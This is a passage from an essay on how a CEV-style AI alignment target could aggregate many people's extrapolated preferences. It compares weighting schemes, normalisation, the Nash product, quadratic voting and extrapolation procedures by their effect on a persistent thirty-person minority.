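Yudkowsky was right that people need some way to correct the boundaries, because starting with individual wishes could make bad ones permanent. The case of infants also shows that "over themselves" is less simple than it sounds. But starting with a collective decision could permanently remove some people's power to object. If 80 per cent of people voted to exclude the other 20 per cent, which he admitted was possible, the excluded group could not vote its way back in. A cautious designer might therefore give everyone a protected domain from the start and allow changes only with very broad agreement. That would bring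 back some of the inertia Yudkowsky feared, but it would protect the minority while people looked for mistakes.

### People born into a community

Children born into a community don't choose it as its founders did. If the thirty set up a community under B, some of their grandchildren may be type 1. Unless those grandchildren can leave, separation will have created a new persistent minority inside the community.

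A legal right to leave is not much use to people who don't know of anywhere else to go. Nozick thought that children should learn about the range of communities open to them, but he recognised that some parents would object. A strict religious community, for example, might not want its teenagers to know about a sexually permissive one. The community loses some control over its way of life if outsiders insist on telling them, but otherwise the children's freedom to leave depends on people who want them to stay. The problem is more serious if the community harms its members.

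Yudkowsky suggested that humanity might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next. A rule like this would give children time to develop their own preferences, but it would have to apply in every community, including those that rejected it.

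## Whose preferences count, and how their strength is compared

Babies and unborn grandchildren are as hard a case for a decision that covers everybody as they are for people founding separate communities. Any rule for combining preferences needs a list of the people who count and a weight for each. If the rule uses utilities, it usually also needs a way to compare how strongly different people feel. The 100-person example assumes that each person has the same weight and that a utility of 1 means the same for everyone.

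### Why CEV counts every living human equally

CEV gives equal weight to the extrapolated wishes of all living humans. Arbital defends this mainly as a political bargain. People alive now can support or oppose a project to build a very powerful AI, and giving each of them an equal say is a simple offer they might all accept. Arbital calls it a Schelling point, an option people are likely to converge on because it stands out.

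This bargain does not include the dead. Arbital grants that it might be nice to include the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, but he cannot object if the AI leaves him out. Living people can add him later if a large majority of their extrapolated wishes favour it.

Arbital also leaves out other mammals. Their extrapolated preferences might horrify us, and including them from the start could make a mistake permanent, whereas if they were left out, humans who turned out to care about animals could still protect them. But by Arbital's own account, both arguments would equally justify excluding everyone except the people who build the AI. Its case therefore depends on the bargain, in which animals neither sponsor the project nor threaten to oppose it. People who care about animals would have to use some of their own influence to protect them. This is fair, on Arbital's account, because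 the programmers have no particular reason to side with those people against anyone else.

The bargain doesn't explain why babies and uncontacted tribes should count, since they can't support or oppose anything either. Arbital answers that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, that these people will live in the resulting future, and that their relatives might take offence. These are good reasons, but they would also cover some animals. For example, a young elephant will live in that future too, and many people would be offended if it were ignored.

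Besides weighting everyone equally, Arbital's proposal would give the people who contributed to the project a separate vote on the result of everyone's extrapolated wishes, weighted by how much they contributed. They could reject that result but not amend it.

### Other ways to divide the weight

A commenter on Arbital's page doubted that equal weight for the living stands out as much as Arbital claims, and listed some rival proposals:

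- Alice wants equal weight for every living person.
- Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to people's current influence.
- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for every human who has ever lived.
- Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for people who would have existed in future generations.

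The commenter thought that none of these was clearly right and that people could argue for any of them. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal weights give almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator a reason to fight, because they would lose most of the influence they have now. The commenter compared the choice to that of a new world dictator who wants to be fair. The dictator could divide all resources equally or leave them where they are, and people could reasonably object to either.

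The commenter accepted that a powerful AI would create so much wealth that people who just want happy, normal lives would not need to fight over shares. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those preferences compete for resources however many there are.

This is a strong objection to the claim that equal weights would keep the peace, but a weaker argument for Carol's proposal. If influence determines weight, people have a reason to seize influence before the count, which is the fight Yudkowsky wanted to prevent. Weighting by influence can also reduce a small group's share of the total weight. If each type 1 person had twice the influence of a type 2 person, the thirty type 2 people's chance of winning a random draw would fall from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent.

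Evelyn's proposal has a different problem, because which people will exist depends on what the group decides. If the group chooses A and raises its children to value A, most future people may be type 1. Counting them in advance would mostly add votes for whichever side had already won.

*Age-Weighted Voting*, an online essay, suggests giving young people's votes more weight as a partial substitute for the votes future people can't cast. Young people will share more of the future with them, so this would indirectly give future people a little more weight. The essay notes that the median American voter was 47.5 years old and the average senator 61.8. Age weights can treat people equally over a lifetime, since everyone who grows old was once young. But if the group decides only once, the weights treat people unequally, because those who are already old will never have had the higher weight.

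### Weight and power

Giving people weight doesn't always give them influence. In weighted majority voting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, the group multiplies each vote by the voter's weight and adds up the results. Suppose A and B are the only options. With equal weights, the seventy win 70 to 30. If each vote from the thirty counts double, the seventy still win, 70 to 60. If it counts 2.4 times, the thirty win 72 to 70. The thirty have no influence over this and similar votes until their weight passes 2.33, after which they win all of them.

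The geneticist Lionel Penrose in 1946 and the lawyer John Banzhaf in 1965 independently proposed measuring a voter's power by how often their vote would change the result. The calculation counts the possible combinations of the others' votes in which that voter is decisive. If three blocs have 51, 25 and 24 per cent of the votes, the largest bloc is always decisive and the others never are. If they have 49, 49 and 2 per cent, any two blocs form a majority, so all three have equal power.

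However, this measure can miss a persistent minority because it treats every combination of votes as equally likely. Since majority rule treats all hundred people alike, the measure gives them equal power, even if seventy of them always vote together and the other thirty can never change the result.

Power always matches weight under random dictatorship, by contrast, and grows gradually with weight under the Nash product. If each type 2 person's gain counted 1.2 times as much in the exponent, their expected utility would rise from 0.45 to 0.51, without the sudden jump of a weighted vote.

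### Counting groups instead of people

A rule could also give weight to groups, as federations do when they give every state the same number of seats. In the 100-person example, with D as the disagreement point, counting each type as a single party moves the Nash solution from a mix of A and C to C alone. That raises each type 2 person's expected utility from 0.45 to 0.60. But it also gives the seventy a reason to split into smaller groups, since each group would count as a party.

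| Parties | Nash solution | Type 1 utility | Type 2 utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 type 1, 1 type 2 | C for certain | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 type 1, 1 type 2 | A 17%, C 83% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 type 1, 1 type 2 | A 37.5%, C 62.5% | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 70 type 1, 30 type 2 (every person a party) | A 25%, C 75% | 0.70 | 0.45 |

If the seventy form three parties with identical views, they do better than they would if the rule counted people. The thirty can respond by splitting too. The splitting ends only when everyone is in a party of one, which is the same as counting people. Weighting each party by its membership gives the same result without any splitting.

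Defenders of counting groups can say that a small nation with its own language, for example, is real in a way that a newly registered party is not, because it didn't split off to gain votes. That is a reasonable argument for protecting the nation's language, but using it to set weights would require someone to decide which groups are genuine, and the majority might control that decision.

Counting people has a slower version of the same problem, because a group can gain weight over generations by having more children. Counting only people alive on a fixed date prevents this, as long as nobody knows the date far enough in advance to have more children before it.

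### Changing the unit

Even after we list the hundred people and weight them equally, we still need a common scale to average their utilities. Suppose we multiply every type 2 utility by three and leave the type 1 utilities unchanged.

| Option | Original average | Average with type 2 utilities tripled |
|---|---|---|
| A, type 1's favourite | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B, type 2's favourite | 0.30 | 0.90 |
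| C, a compromise | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| D, nothing done | 0 | 0 |

Averaging now selects C, although only the unit has changed. As with Ann's and Ben's preferences for tea, people's choices don't show which scale is right.

Arrow concluded that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". This seems too strong, since almost everyone would agree that a broken leg is worse for Ann than a stubbed toe is for Ben. Rough comparisons like this may be enough to rule out extreme scales. They are less likely to show whether type 2 people care 1.5 or 1.7 times as much as type 1 people, which matters in the example because averaging switches from A to C at about 1.6.

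An AI might try to measure people's feelings directly. Arbital mentions this idea for a person with circular preferences about pizza, who could be given whichever slice their neurotransmitters indicate they would enjoy most. But it also mentions a vegetarian who would most enjoy pepperoni, and giving them pepperoni would not help them. The strength of a feeling is therefore different from the strength of a preference, and measuring one doesn't necessarily measure the other.

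Asking people to grade the options, for example from excellent to terrible, doesn't avoid the problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that some people may be tougher graders than others, so the same grade can mean different things.

A cruder approach is to infer strength of feeling from rankings. With four options, the Borda count gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last. Type 1 people are indifferent between B and D, so those options split the point for third place. A gets 225 points and C gets 200. As Nitzan and Nitzan note, the Borda count assumes that everyone who ranks an option in a given place feels equally strongly about it.

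The points also depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose the group adds a slightly worse copy of C, worth 0.59 to everyone. Nobody has a reason to choose the copy, but it widens the gap between A and C on type 2 ballots. C now wins with 300 points to A's 295, although nobody cares any more or less about A and C than before.

Nitzan and Nitzan compare the Borda count with majority rule by measuring how badly each violates the other's principle. In this example, majority rule would choose A, which has 5 fewer points than C out of 300, a violation of about 2 per cent. The Borda count chooses C, although 70 people prefer A and only 30 prefer C, a violation of (70 − 30)/70, or 57 per cent. Averaging these violations over many possible sets of preferences, they find that majority rule does better. But they measure strength of preference by Borda points, so their method can't measure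 how much a minority really has at stake.

Even with a perfect scale, we would still need a rule for choosing between A and C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that if we can fully compare people's welfare, a short list of further conditions leaves only two kinds of rule. One favors the option with the highest total welfare, though versions of it may break ties differently. The other favors the option that is best for the worst-off person and uses the next worst-off to break ties. In the example, the first chooses A and the second chooses C.

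### Giving everyone the same range or spread

Normalisation means putting different people's utilities on a common scale before combining them. The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defended range normalisation, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord preferred variance normalisation, which gives everybody's utilities the same variance across the options. The simplest version divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

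Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing among four restaurants. Ann loves the Indian one and barely cares about the others. Ben likes the Thai and Italian ones equally and doesn't care for the other two.

| Restaurant | Ann, same range | Ben, same range | Total | Ann, same variance | Ben, same variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 | 0 | 2.38 |
| Thai | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
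| Italian | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| French | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under range normalisation they go to the Thai restaurant, and under variance normalisation they go to the Indian one. Ann's utilities are mostly close together, with a standard deviation of 0.42 compared with Ben's 0.50, so variance normalisation scales hers up more. This method therefore favours people who care a lot about one option and little about the differences between the rest. Range normalisation is better for people like Ben, who divide the options evenly into good and bad. A minority with one vital concern would usually prefer variance normalisation.

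In the original 100-person example, A still wins under both methods. Tripling type 2's utilities no longer changes that, because normalisation removes the factor of three.

That is also the main weakness of both methods. When there are only two options, range normalisation makes the gap between them 1 for everyone, and variance normalisation makes it 2 for everyone, so averaging becomes majority rule. The seventy would win even if the choice between A and B were a matter of life and death for the thirty and a matter of taste for the seventy.

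Normalising over many decisions preserves more information. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there are ten decisions, the seventy care about all of them equally, and the thirty care five times as much about the first as about each of the others. If each person's preferences are scaled so that their range over all ten decisions is 1, the first decision is worth 5/14 to each of the thirty and 1/10 to each of the seventy. The thirty win it by about 10.7 to 7 and lose the other nine. Their strong preference about the first decision now counts, but only relative to their own other preferences.

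Unwanted options can affect the result too. Suppose the hundred people also have option F from the bargaining example, worth −1 to type 1 people and 0 to type 2. Range normalisation now scales the seventy's utilities from F at 0 to A at 1, which raises C from 0.6 to 0.8 for each of them. C's average rises to 0.74, so it beats A at 0.70. Variance normalisation also switches to C. Adding F helps the minority here, but it would hurt them if F were terrible for the thirty instead. The differences between their normalised utilities for the other options would then shrink, so listing an option that is terrible for a minority could weaken their influence over the choice among the rest.

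### What the Nash product ignores

The Nash product needs a zero point for each person but no common unit, since rescaling one person's gains doesn't change how it ranks the options.

The drawback is that the Nash product ignores how much one person gains compared with another. Suppose there is one dose of a drug, which would cure either Ann's severe migraine or Ben's slight headache, and neither gets any relief without it. Maximizing the Nash product gives each of them a 50% chance of the dose, even if Ann's relief is worth a thousand times as much as Ben's. If people's gains can be compared, this leaves out the most important fact about the case.

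The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a head-count rule, which uses zero points differently. It selects the option that leaves the fewest people below some threshold, such as a poverty line. If A were worth −1 to each type 2 person, it would put thirty people below zero, so the rule would favour an option that put nobody there. This protects a minority without measuring how strongly anyone feels. But the rule treats someone just below the line the same as someone far below it, so it would let thirty people suffer badly to lift thirty-one others slightly over the line.

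### Whether strong preferences should protect a minority

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed with several co-authors, is a practical way to count strength of feeling. In one version, everyone gets the same number of credits to spend over a series of decisions, and casting n votes on a decision costs n² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so if a vote has the same chance of changing each result, you do best by buying votes in proportion to how much you care about each decision.

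Suppose everyone has 100 credits for the ten decisions in the earlier example. The seventy spread theirs evenly and cast about 3.2 votes each on every decision, or 221 in total. The thirty each cast about 8.6 votes on the decision they care most about, and win it with 257. To win, they need to care about that decision at least 3.3 times as much as about each of the others. If the seventy gave it the same priority, the seventy would still win, as they would with storable votes.

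Equal credits are also a form of normalisation. The squares of each person's votes add up to 100, which gives everyone's utilities the same variance across all possible combinations of results. Quadratic voting therefore can't show that the thirty care more than the seventy overall. An AI that already knew everyone's priorities could reach the same result by variance normalisation, without a vote.

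Relying on strength of feeling can let fanatics impose their preferences on others. Suppose one person wants everyone in a group of a hundred to follow his diet, and cares 200 times as much as each of the others cares about choosing their own food. If those strengths are on a common scale, averaging gives him his way, 200 to 99. Equal credits would stop him, because he could cast only 10 votes and the others could cast 99 by spending one credit each. But ten people like him could beat ninety who spent one credit each, by 100 votes to 90. So the system that lets thirty people protect their religion could also let ten people impose theirs on everyone else, unless the others noticed and spent more.

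Nozick imagined an even more extreme case, the utility monster, which always gains more from taking something than others lose by giving it up. Like the cookie lover in Garrabrant's example, the monster would get everything if the group added up utilities, so a minority of one would leave the majority with nothing. This is a strong argument against letting strength of preference count without limit, but a weaker one against counting it at all, because most people differ far less than this and normalisation would limit the monster's influence.

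The people who most need protection may not have strong preferences. A group that has lost every vote for generations may have learned to expect and want little. If protection depends on how strongly people feel, members of this group could get less of it than someone who has always had his way and is furious about losing once.

A rule can instead give extra weight to people who are badly off. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes prioritarian rules, which raise each person's welfare to a power between 0 and 1 before adding the results. This makes a gain count for more when it goes to someone with less. If we use square roots and treat the utilities in the original example as welfare, A scores 70 and C scores 77.5, so C wins. The dietary fanatic's 200 shrinks to about 14 and no longer outweighs the other 99 people. The rule would protect the thirty even if they didn't feel strongly, but only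 if somebody could compare both the units and the zero points of their welfare scales with everyone else's.

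## What extrapolation changes

The 100-person example assumes that the seventy and the thirty would still disagree after learning more and thinking longer. If all 100 would come to want the same option, any rule that respects unanimity would choose it, and the thirty would need no protection. How much the choice of rule matters therefore depends on how much disagreement remains after extrapolation.

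### Disagreements that extrapolation might remove

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to reduce several kinds of disagreement. People who have guessed differently about the facts would correct their guesses if they knew more. People who have settled for a poor solution to a problem might all see a better one if they thought for longer. He also expected fewer conflicts caused by impulses that people would rather not have.

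Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI that could examine Fred's mind might find that he just hates Steve and made up that reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes, and Fred and Steve would then agree that Steve should live.

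Forethought's essay on convergence accepts that much moral disagreement may come from different factual beliefs or mistakes in reasoning. For example, two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to affect society differently. A very capable AI could settle many such factual questions and point out mistakes in reasoning that people would immediately recognise. But finding examples like this is easier than estimating what share of all disagreements they make up.

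Many societies have moved towards similar views on slavery, democracy and the position of women, which is some further reason to hope that reflection leads people to agree. Forethought doubts that reflection caused this shift. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian, and people might regard that as progress. Countries also have practical reasons to adopt each other's values, such as easier trade and a lower risk of war. Neither the outcomes of wars nor these practical reasons suggest that further reflection would bring people's views closer together.

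### Disagreements that might remain

People who agree today may not have reflected long enough to disagree. Forethought compares them to two walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions. After ten metres they are still close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart.

How far people's views diverge as they reflect depends on whether anything pulls them together. Suppose two people start with the same view, and each step of reflection changes the gap between them at random. After 100 steps, the typical gap would be ten times its size after the first step. If each step also closed a tenth of the existing gap, the typical gap would level off at about 2.3 times its size after the first step. So the main question is whether evidence and argument pull people's values together, as they often do with factual beliefs.

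The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that reason alone can bring people to agree. On her view, what people have reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with. A Caligula who enjoys torture could think everything through without contradicting himself and still have reason to torture people. Human beings may well agree with each other more than with him, but only because they happen to share a human nature.

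Forethought thinks human nature alone wouldn't make people agree in detail. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They might also reflect differently, with one trusting her first intuitions and the other preferring simple theories.

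Some present agreement could even disappear. Suppose one person thinks a good life is a pleasant one, and another thinks it is one that satisfies our preferences. Both want people to be healthy. But with enough technology, the first might favour a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly had preferences, and the second might think this worse than an ordinary life.

These arguments are persuasive about the finer details of an ideal future. Forethought asks whether most people would find the correct moral view and act on it closely enough to achieve most of the future's potential value. But choosing among four options requires much less agreement. The two utilitarians could both prefer C to D while disagreeing about the best kind of happiness. Extrapolation is therefore more likely to settle broad choices, such as whether to prevent a disaster, than what to do with the future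 afterwards.

### When one person's extrapolated selves disagree

Extrapolation might not even give a single answer for one person. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that it is unworkable to define what is good for someone as what they would prefer if fully informed. He objected that people's outlooks change over time, so fully informed versions of Ann from different years might want different things. He also argued that Ann might have to live two lives to compare them properly, but living one first could change her opinion of the other.

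A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay about these objections, defended extrapolation, doubting that living a life is always the best way to judge it. A heroin addict thinks heroin is a great idea, but that is no reason to give it to someone who isn't addicted. An AI could instead apply a person's present values to an accurate model of each life, without forgetting either. If the person's extrapolated versions still disagreed, the AI could model as many as possible and let them bargain in a moral parliament.

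Another commenter asked why a parliament should be good enough to settle conflicts between one person's versions when people don't accept it as a final answer to conflicts between different people. This is a serious problem, because a minority can lose influence before anybody compares different people. Suppose each type 2 person has ten equally likely extrapolated versions, of which six come to prefer A and four still prefer B. If the majority of versions decides for each person, all hundred people support A, and random dictatorship gives B no chance. If the AI keeps every version, 120 of the 1,000 versions support B, so B has a 12 per cent chance.

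### Evidence from deliberation

The closest thing to an experiment on extrapolation is a forum where people learn about an issue and discuss it with others who disagree. In a deliberative poll, the organisers choose a representative sample of up to a few hundred people, pay them to take part and provide trained facilitators. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help far more people deliberate, and summarise earlier studies of deliberative forums. Participants in those studies learned more facts, became more moderate in their opinions, and were more willing to accept results they had not wanted. They also felt less contempt for their opponents, and this effect lasted.

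People can become more moderate without agreeing. Suppose seventy people start at 0 on a scale and thirty start at 1, and discussion moves them to 0.2 and 0.8. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, but a vote between the two positions would still split 70 to 30. Moderation would help the thirty more under averaging than under voting, because averaging selects C instead of A once everyone values C at more than 0.70.

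Accepting a result is also different from wanting it. After a fair discussion, a type 2 person might accept A even though it is still worth 0 to them. An AI that counted this as agreement would penalise people for accepting a loss gracefully.

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator developed at Google DeepMind, drafts a statement that members of a group might all endorse and revises it after they criticise it. People who endorse the final statement may have reached a common view, or its wording may suit several different views. Enríquez and colleagues warn that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority opinions.

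Even the best results from these forums would be weak evidence about idealised reflection. Participants have limited time and keep most of their old habits and loyalties. Yudkowsky wanted to approximate what people would think after a year of thought or fifty years of growing up. The organisers also choose the question and much of the information participants receive. At most, the studies show that the first few steps of reflection can bring people closer together. Later steps might not, as Forethought's walkers illustrate.

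### Extrapolating people together or apart

The result may also depend on whether an AI extrapolates people as a society or one at a time. CEV extrapolates them as a society, based on what they would want if they "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky did not want to model who someone would become "alone in a padded cell". Real people grow up among others, and he thought this could make them kinder.

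Extrapolating people's preferences together could help a minority by giving it a chance to persuade the majority. According to Forethought, societies became less cruel and discriminatory partly because victims protested, went on strike and built movements. If an AI extrapolated each person's preferences separately, the majority would never have to respond to the minority's arguments or protests.

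However, a majority can also pressure a minority until its beliefs change. Forethought describes how the Mormon Church defended polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president reported a divine revelation that Mormons should stop marrying more than one wife. What began as compliance became sincere belief, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. An AI extrapolating the views of Mormons in 1880 might have predicted a different result if it considered them in isolation than if it included the government.

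A simple model shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the AI repeatedly puts people into random groups of three, and everyone adopts the majority view in their group. In a large population, if a fraction p of people are type 2, the average fraction after one round is 3p² − 2p³. The table shows what happens to a minority that starts at 30 per cent, and what each remaining member gets if the group maximises the Nash product with D as the disagreement point.

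| Rounds of discussion | Type 2 share | Chance of B under random dictatorship | Type 2 utility under the Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 12% | 12% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 4% | 4% | 0.06 |

Proportional rules don't protect against this, because they give each view a share based on how many people still hold it. In the model, the discussion is itself a series of majority votes. If people instead copied one randomly chosen person in each round, the minority's expected share would stay at 30 per cent.

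Whether the converts have lost anything depends on why they changed their minds. If they heard a good argument, they now want A, and the smaller share for B is correct. If they gave in to pressure, the AI is treating their defeat as a preference for A. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this by saying that CEV might judge some social influences not worth extrapolating. But if the majority's wishes determine which influences count, its members may well classify their own pressure as persuasion.

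Extrapolating people separately would keep all thirty, along with some disagreements that discussion would have removed. Enríquez and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how extreme their political opponents are. An AI could correct that mistake while extrapolating each person separately, but it would have more difficulty reproducing the sympathy people might develop by living alongside each other, or the new options they might invent together.

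An AI could work out both versions and compare them, but this would put the minority at a disadvantage. If a type 2 person would want B after reflecting alone and A after growing up with everyone else, the AI might treat her wish as unpredictable. The coherence rule gives unpredictable wishes less weight, so her veto would weaken, while type 1 people who wanted A either way would keep their full influence. One way to avoid this is to use joint discussion to find new options and let separately extrapolated people judge them.

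The stage at which the group bargains also matters, even if nobody changes anyone else's mind. Forethought points out that many people could get most of what they want from a modest amount of wealth, so a bargain made now could satisfy them and leave plenty for others. Once they were extremely rich, they might value each further gain as much as the last and be much harder to satisfy. A minority that wanted distant galaxies might therefore do better if the group bargained early.

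### Changing preferences before the count

If an AI reads people's preferences directly, nobody can gain by filling in a ballot dishonestly. This removes the main practical advantage of random dictatorship, that it gives people no reason to lie, and makes rules such as the Nash product easier to defend. But people could still change the preferences the AI will read. Yudkowsky touched on this when he wrote that he would like his personal choices to affect the result, but without tempting him to manipulate his "extrapolated vote".

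Suppose the seventy know that the AI will maximise the Nash product with D as the disagreement point. They could no longer gain by pretending that C was worth only 0.4 to them. But they might spend years teaching themselves to despise compromise, until C really was worth 0.4. A's chance would then double to 50 per cent, as it would have if the lie had worked.

The seventy would be better off by their original values, but would still expect only 0.70 by their new ones, because they would now enjoy the compromise less. The plan therefore appeals to people who care more about what happens than about their own satisfaction, as people with strong moral or political goals often do.

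People can also gain influence by refusing to reflect. Suppose open-minded reflection would lead ten of the seventy and ten of the thirty to change sides. If only the thirty refused to reflect, they would keep their ten and gain ten from the seventy, making the split sixty to forty. Forethought suggests that many people would accept only advice that leaves some starting belief unchanged, such as a religion or environmentalism, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. CEV makes some allowance for this, because its procedure includes people's wishes about how the AI should extrapolate them.

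| | The thirty reflect freely | The thirty refuse to change sides |
|---|---|---|
| The seventy reflect freely | 70 to 30 | 60 to 40 |
| The seventy refuse to change sides | 80 to 20 | 70 to 30 |

Each side ends up with more people if it refuses, whatever the other does. If both refuse, the totals are the same as if both had reflected freely, but twenty people never reach the view they would have found more convincing.

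An AI could try to ignore preferences that people adopted only to gain influence. It might ask whether the seventy would still despise compromise if they remembered why they had started. This is reasonable when the motive is clear, but it could penalize a persecuted community whose members had deliberately strengthened their faith to survive. It would be fairer to use the preferences everyone had before anybody knew about the project, if the AI could reconstruct them.

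People might also try to influence the settings of the extrapolation. In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, al-Qaeda programmers agree to include all of humanity but want to extrapolate far enough for everybody to accept Islam, which they expect would eventually happen. Other programmers could likewise choose a distance that favoured their own views. A minority could lose influence because somebody else decided how far to extrapolate, even if all its members had honest and stable preferences.

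### Letting extrapolated people choose the rule

Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolated people could correct the programmers' choices themselves. He used "renormalisation" for the step in which the first procedure rewrites or replaces itself:

1. The programmers write an initial dynamic that is good enough to answer complicated questions about what people would want.
2. The AI uses it to ask what procedure humanity would want instead. More generally, it asks for "a piece of code that humanity wants to run".
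3. The answer replaces the initial dynamic. It might be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution, or something that doesn't extrapolate wishes at all.
4. The new procedure can make further changes in the same way, perhaps until it would choose to keep itself.

Each round has to start from a definition that people already have. Yudkowsky used wisdom as an example. An AI can first work out how people would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster. It can't start with how they would define it if they were wiser, because "wiser" has not been defined yet. Once it has the first definition, it can work out what definition people who were wiser in that sense would choose, and repeat this step until the definition stops changing.

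Choosing an aggregation rule raises the same difficulty. If extrapolated people disagree about which rule to use, the AI needs another rule to combine their opinions about rules, and they may disagree about that one too. Going up another level helps only if people agree more there. Yudkowsky stopped the regress by letting the programmers choose the starting point, since "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum".

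The starting rule may determine the result. Suppose the hundred people have to choose between four rules, and care only about what each rule would give them in the original example. The last column shows what happens if they make this choice under each rule.

| Rule in force | Type 1 utility | Type 2 utility | Rule it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 1 | 0 | Majority rule |
| Random dictatorship | 0.70 | 0.30 | Majority rule (70%) or maximin (30%) |
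| Nash product, with D as the disagreement point | 0.70 | 0.45 | Nash product |
| Maximin | 0.60 | 0.60 | Maximin |

If the group uses majority rule, the Nash product or maximin to choose a rule, it keeps the one it started with, so repeating the process would never show which is best. If it uses random dictatorship, it switches to another rule, and 70 per cent of the time that rule is the worst one for the thirty. If the group instead changed rules only when nobody would lose by it, it would replace random dictatorship with the Nash product, which is better for the thirty and just as good for the seventy. It would still keep any of the other three rules if it started with one of them.

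Yudkowsky recognised that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results. He suggested that the AI could survey the possibilities and check whether one was obviously best. If several were good by their own standards, he didn't mind which one humanity got, as long as it was a good place to live. Someone who would do well under all of them can accept this more easily, but in the example, the thirty get nothing under one stable rule and 0.60 under another.

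The example is pessimistic because it assumes that people judge rules only by what they would get. Extrapolated people might care about fairness, and the seventy might choose a rule that protected the thirty even if they got less themselves. But extrapolation makes agreement harder in one way, because people who knew more could better predict that majority rule would always favour the seventy.

As a final safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He thought the programmers might try about two more procedures if the first failed, but that going through sixteen to find a result they liked would be gerrymandering. A Last Judge could reject a future in which 80 per cent of people had disenfranchised the rest, but could not tell the AI what to do instead. The safeguard would also depend on that one person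 noticing the minority's complaint and taking it seriously.

### Fixing the voting method in advance

Designers could stop the regress more openly by choosing a voting method at the start and extrapolating only the voters. An AI would first estimate what each person wanted. It would use their actions and what they said they approved of to separate their preferences from their biases. It would then create a software proxy for each person, and the proxies would vote repeatedly, adjusting their votes in response to earlier rounds, until one option clearly won.

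Repeated voting would make the result depend less on the quirks of a single ballot. If three options each had a third of the vote, some proxies might switch to a compromise. But repeated voting would do little for a persistent minority under majority rule, because the seventy proxies that favoured A would have no reason to switch. The designers, not the proxies, would need to choose a method that gave the thirty a share.

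This approach makes the designers' moral assumptions visible. A minority can check before the vote whether the method counts everybody equally and what happens to those who lose. Under renormalisation, the minority may get better protection or lose the protection it has, and it cannot know which in advance.

A fixed method best suits something like a hospital, which could try it for a year and replace it if it worked badly. For decisions about the whole human future, people would need a way to amend the method, and its designers would have to decide how many people must agree to a change.

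## Preferences for harming others

A voting method that counts everybody equally also counts people who want to hurt others. Giving a minority more influence makes cruelty less likely if the majority wants to hurt them, but more likely if the minority is the cruel side. A rule that prevents cruelty may still do nothing for an ordinary minority. In the 100-person example, majority rule leaves the thirty with nothing even though nobody wishes anyone harm.

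### Cruel majorities

A majority can do great damage even if its preference for harm is weak. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Thomas Cederborg imagines that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would mildly like a powerful AI to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Any rule that always picks the option that a majority prefers to each alternative would choose this outcome. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would not risk a civil war over such a plan, but a very powerful AI could carry it out at no risk to the majority.

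Averaging would stop this particular plan. If each of 51 people gained 0.01 and each of the other 49 lost 1, the gains would total 0.51 and the losses 49. But averaging doesn't protect victims whose utilities it leaves out.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20 per cent of people were nice, or would become nice when an AI extrapolated their wishes. The other 80 per cent would be too selfish to vote for their own misery, but they might vote to let anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. Of the voters, only the 20 per cent who cared about fairness would lose by this. The 80 per cent might also vote to disenfranchise the 20 per cent, or to make sure that they grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" under CEV.

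He guessed that most people wish they were better than they are, although he admitted he had no good evidence for it. If so, extrapolation would already give less weight to the hatreds people wish they didn't have. He saw no need for the programmers to pick out compassion and discard hatred themselves, because their preference for compassion came from the same kind of mind the AI would consult. This is reassuring only if the wish to be better is common, and in the 80 and 20 per cent scenario most people might lack it.

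Even this scenario did not persuade Yudkowsky to write a bill of rights into the first procedure. He argued that an AI has nowhere to look up an inalienable right except in the minds of people who believe in it. If most people don't believe in it, those who do might lose. He thought programmers who fixed the answer in advance would be taking over the world. He expected humanity to add a bill of rights later, which might bind every system after it, but in his scenario the 80 per cent would write it.

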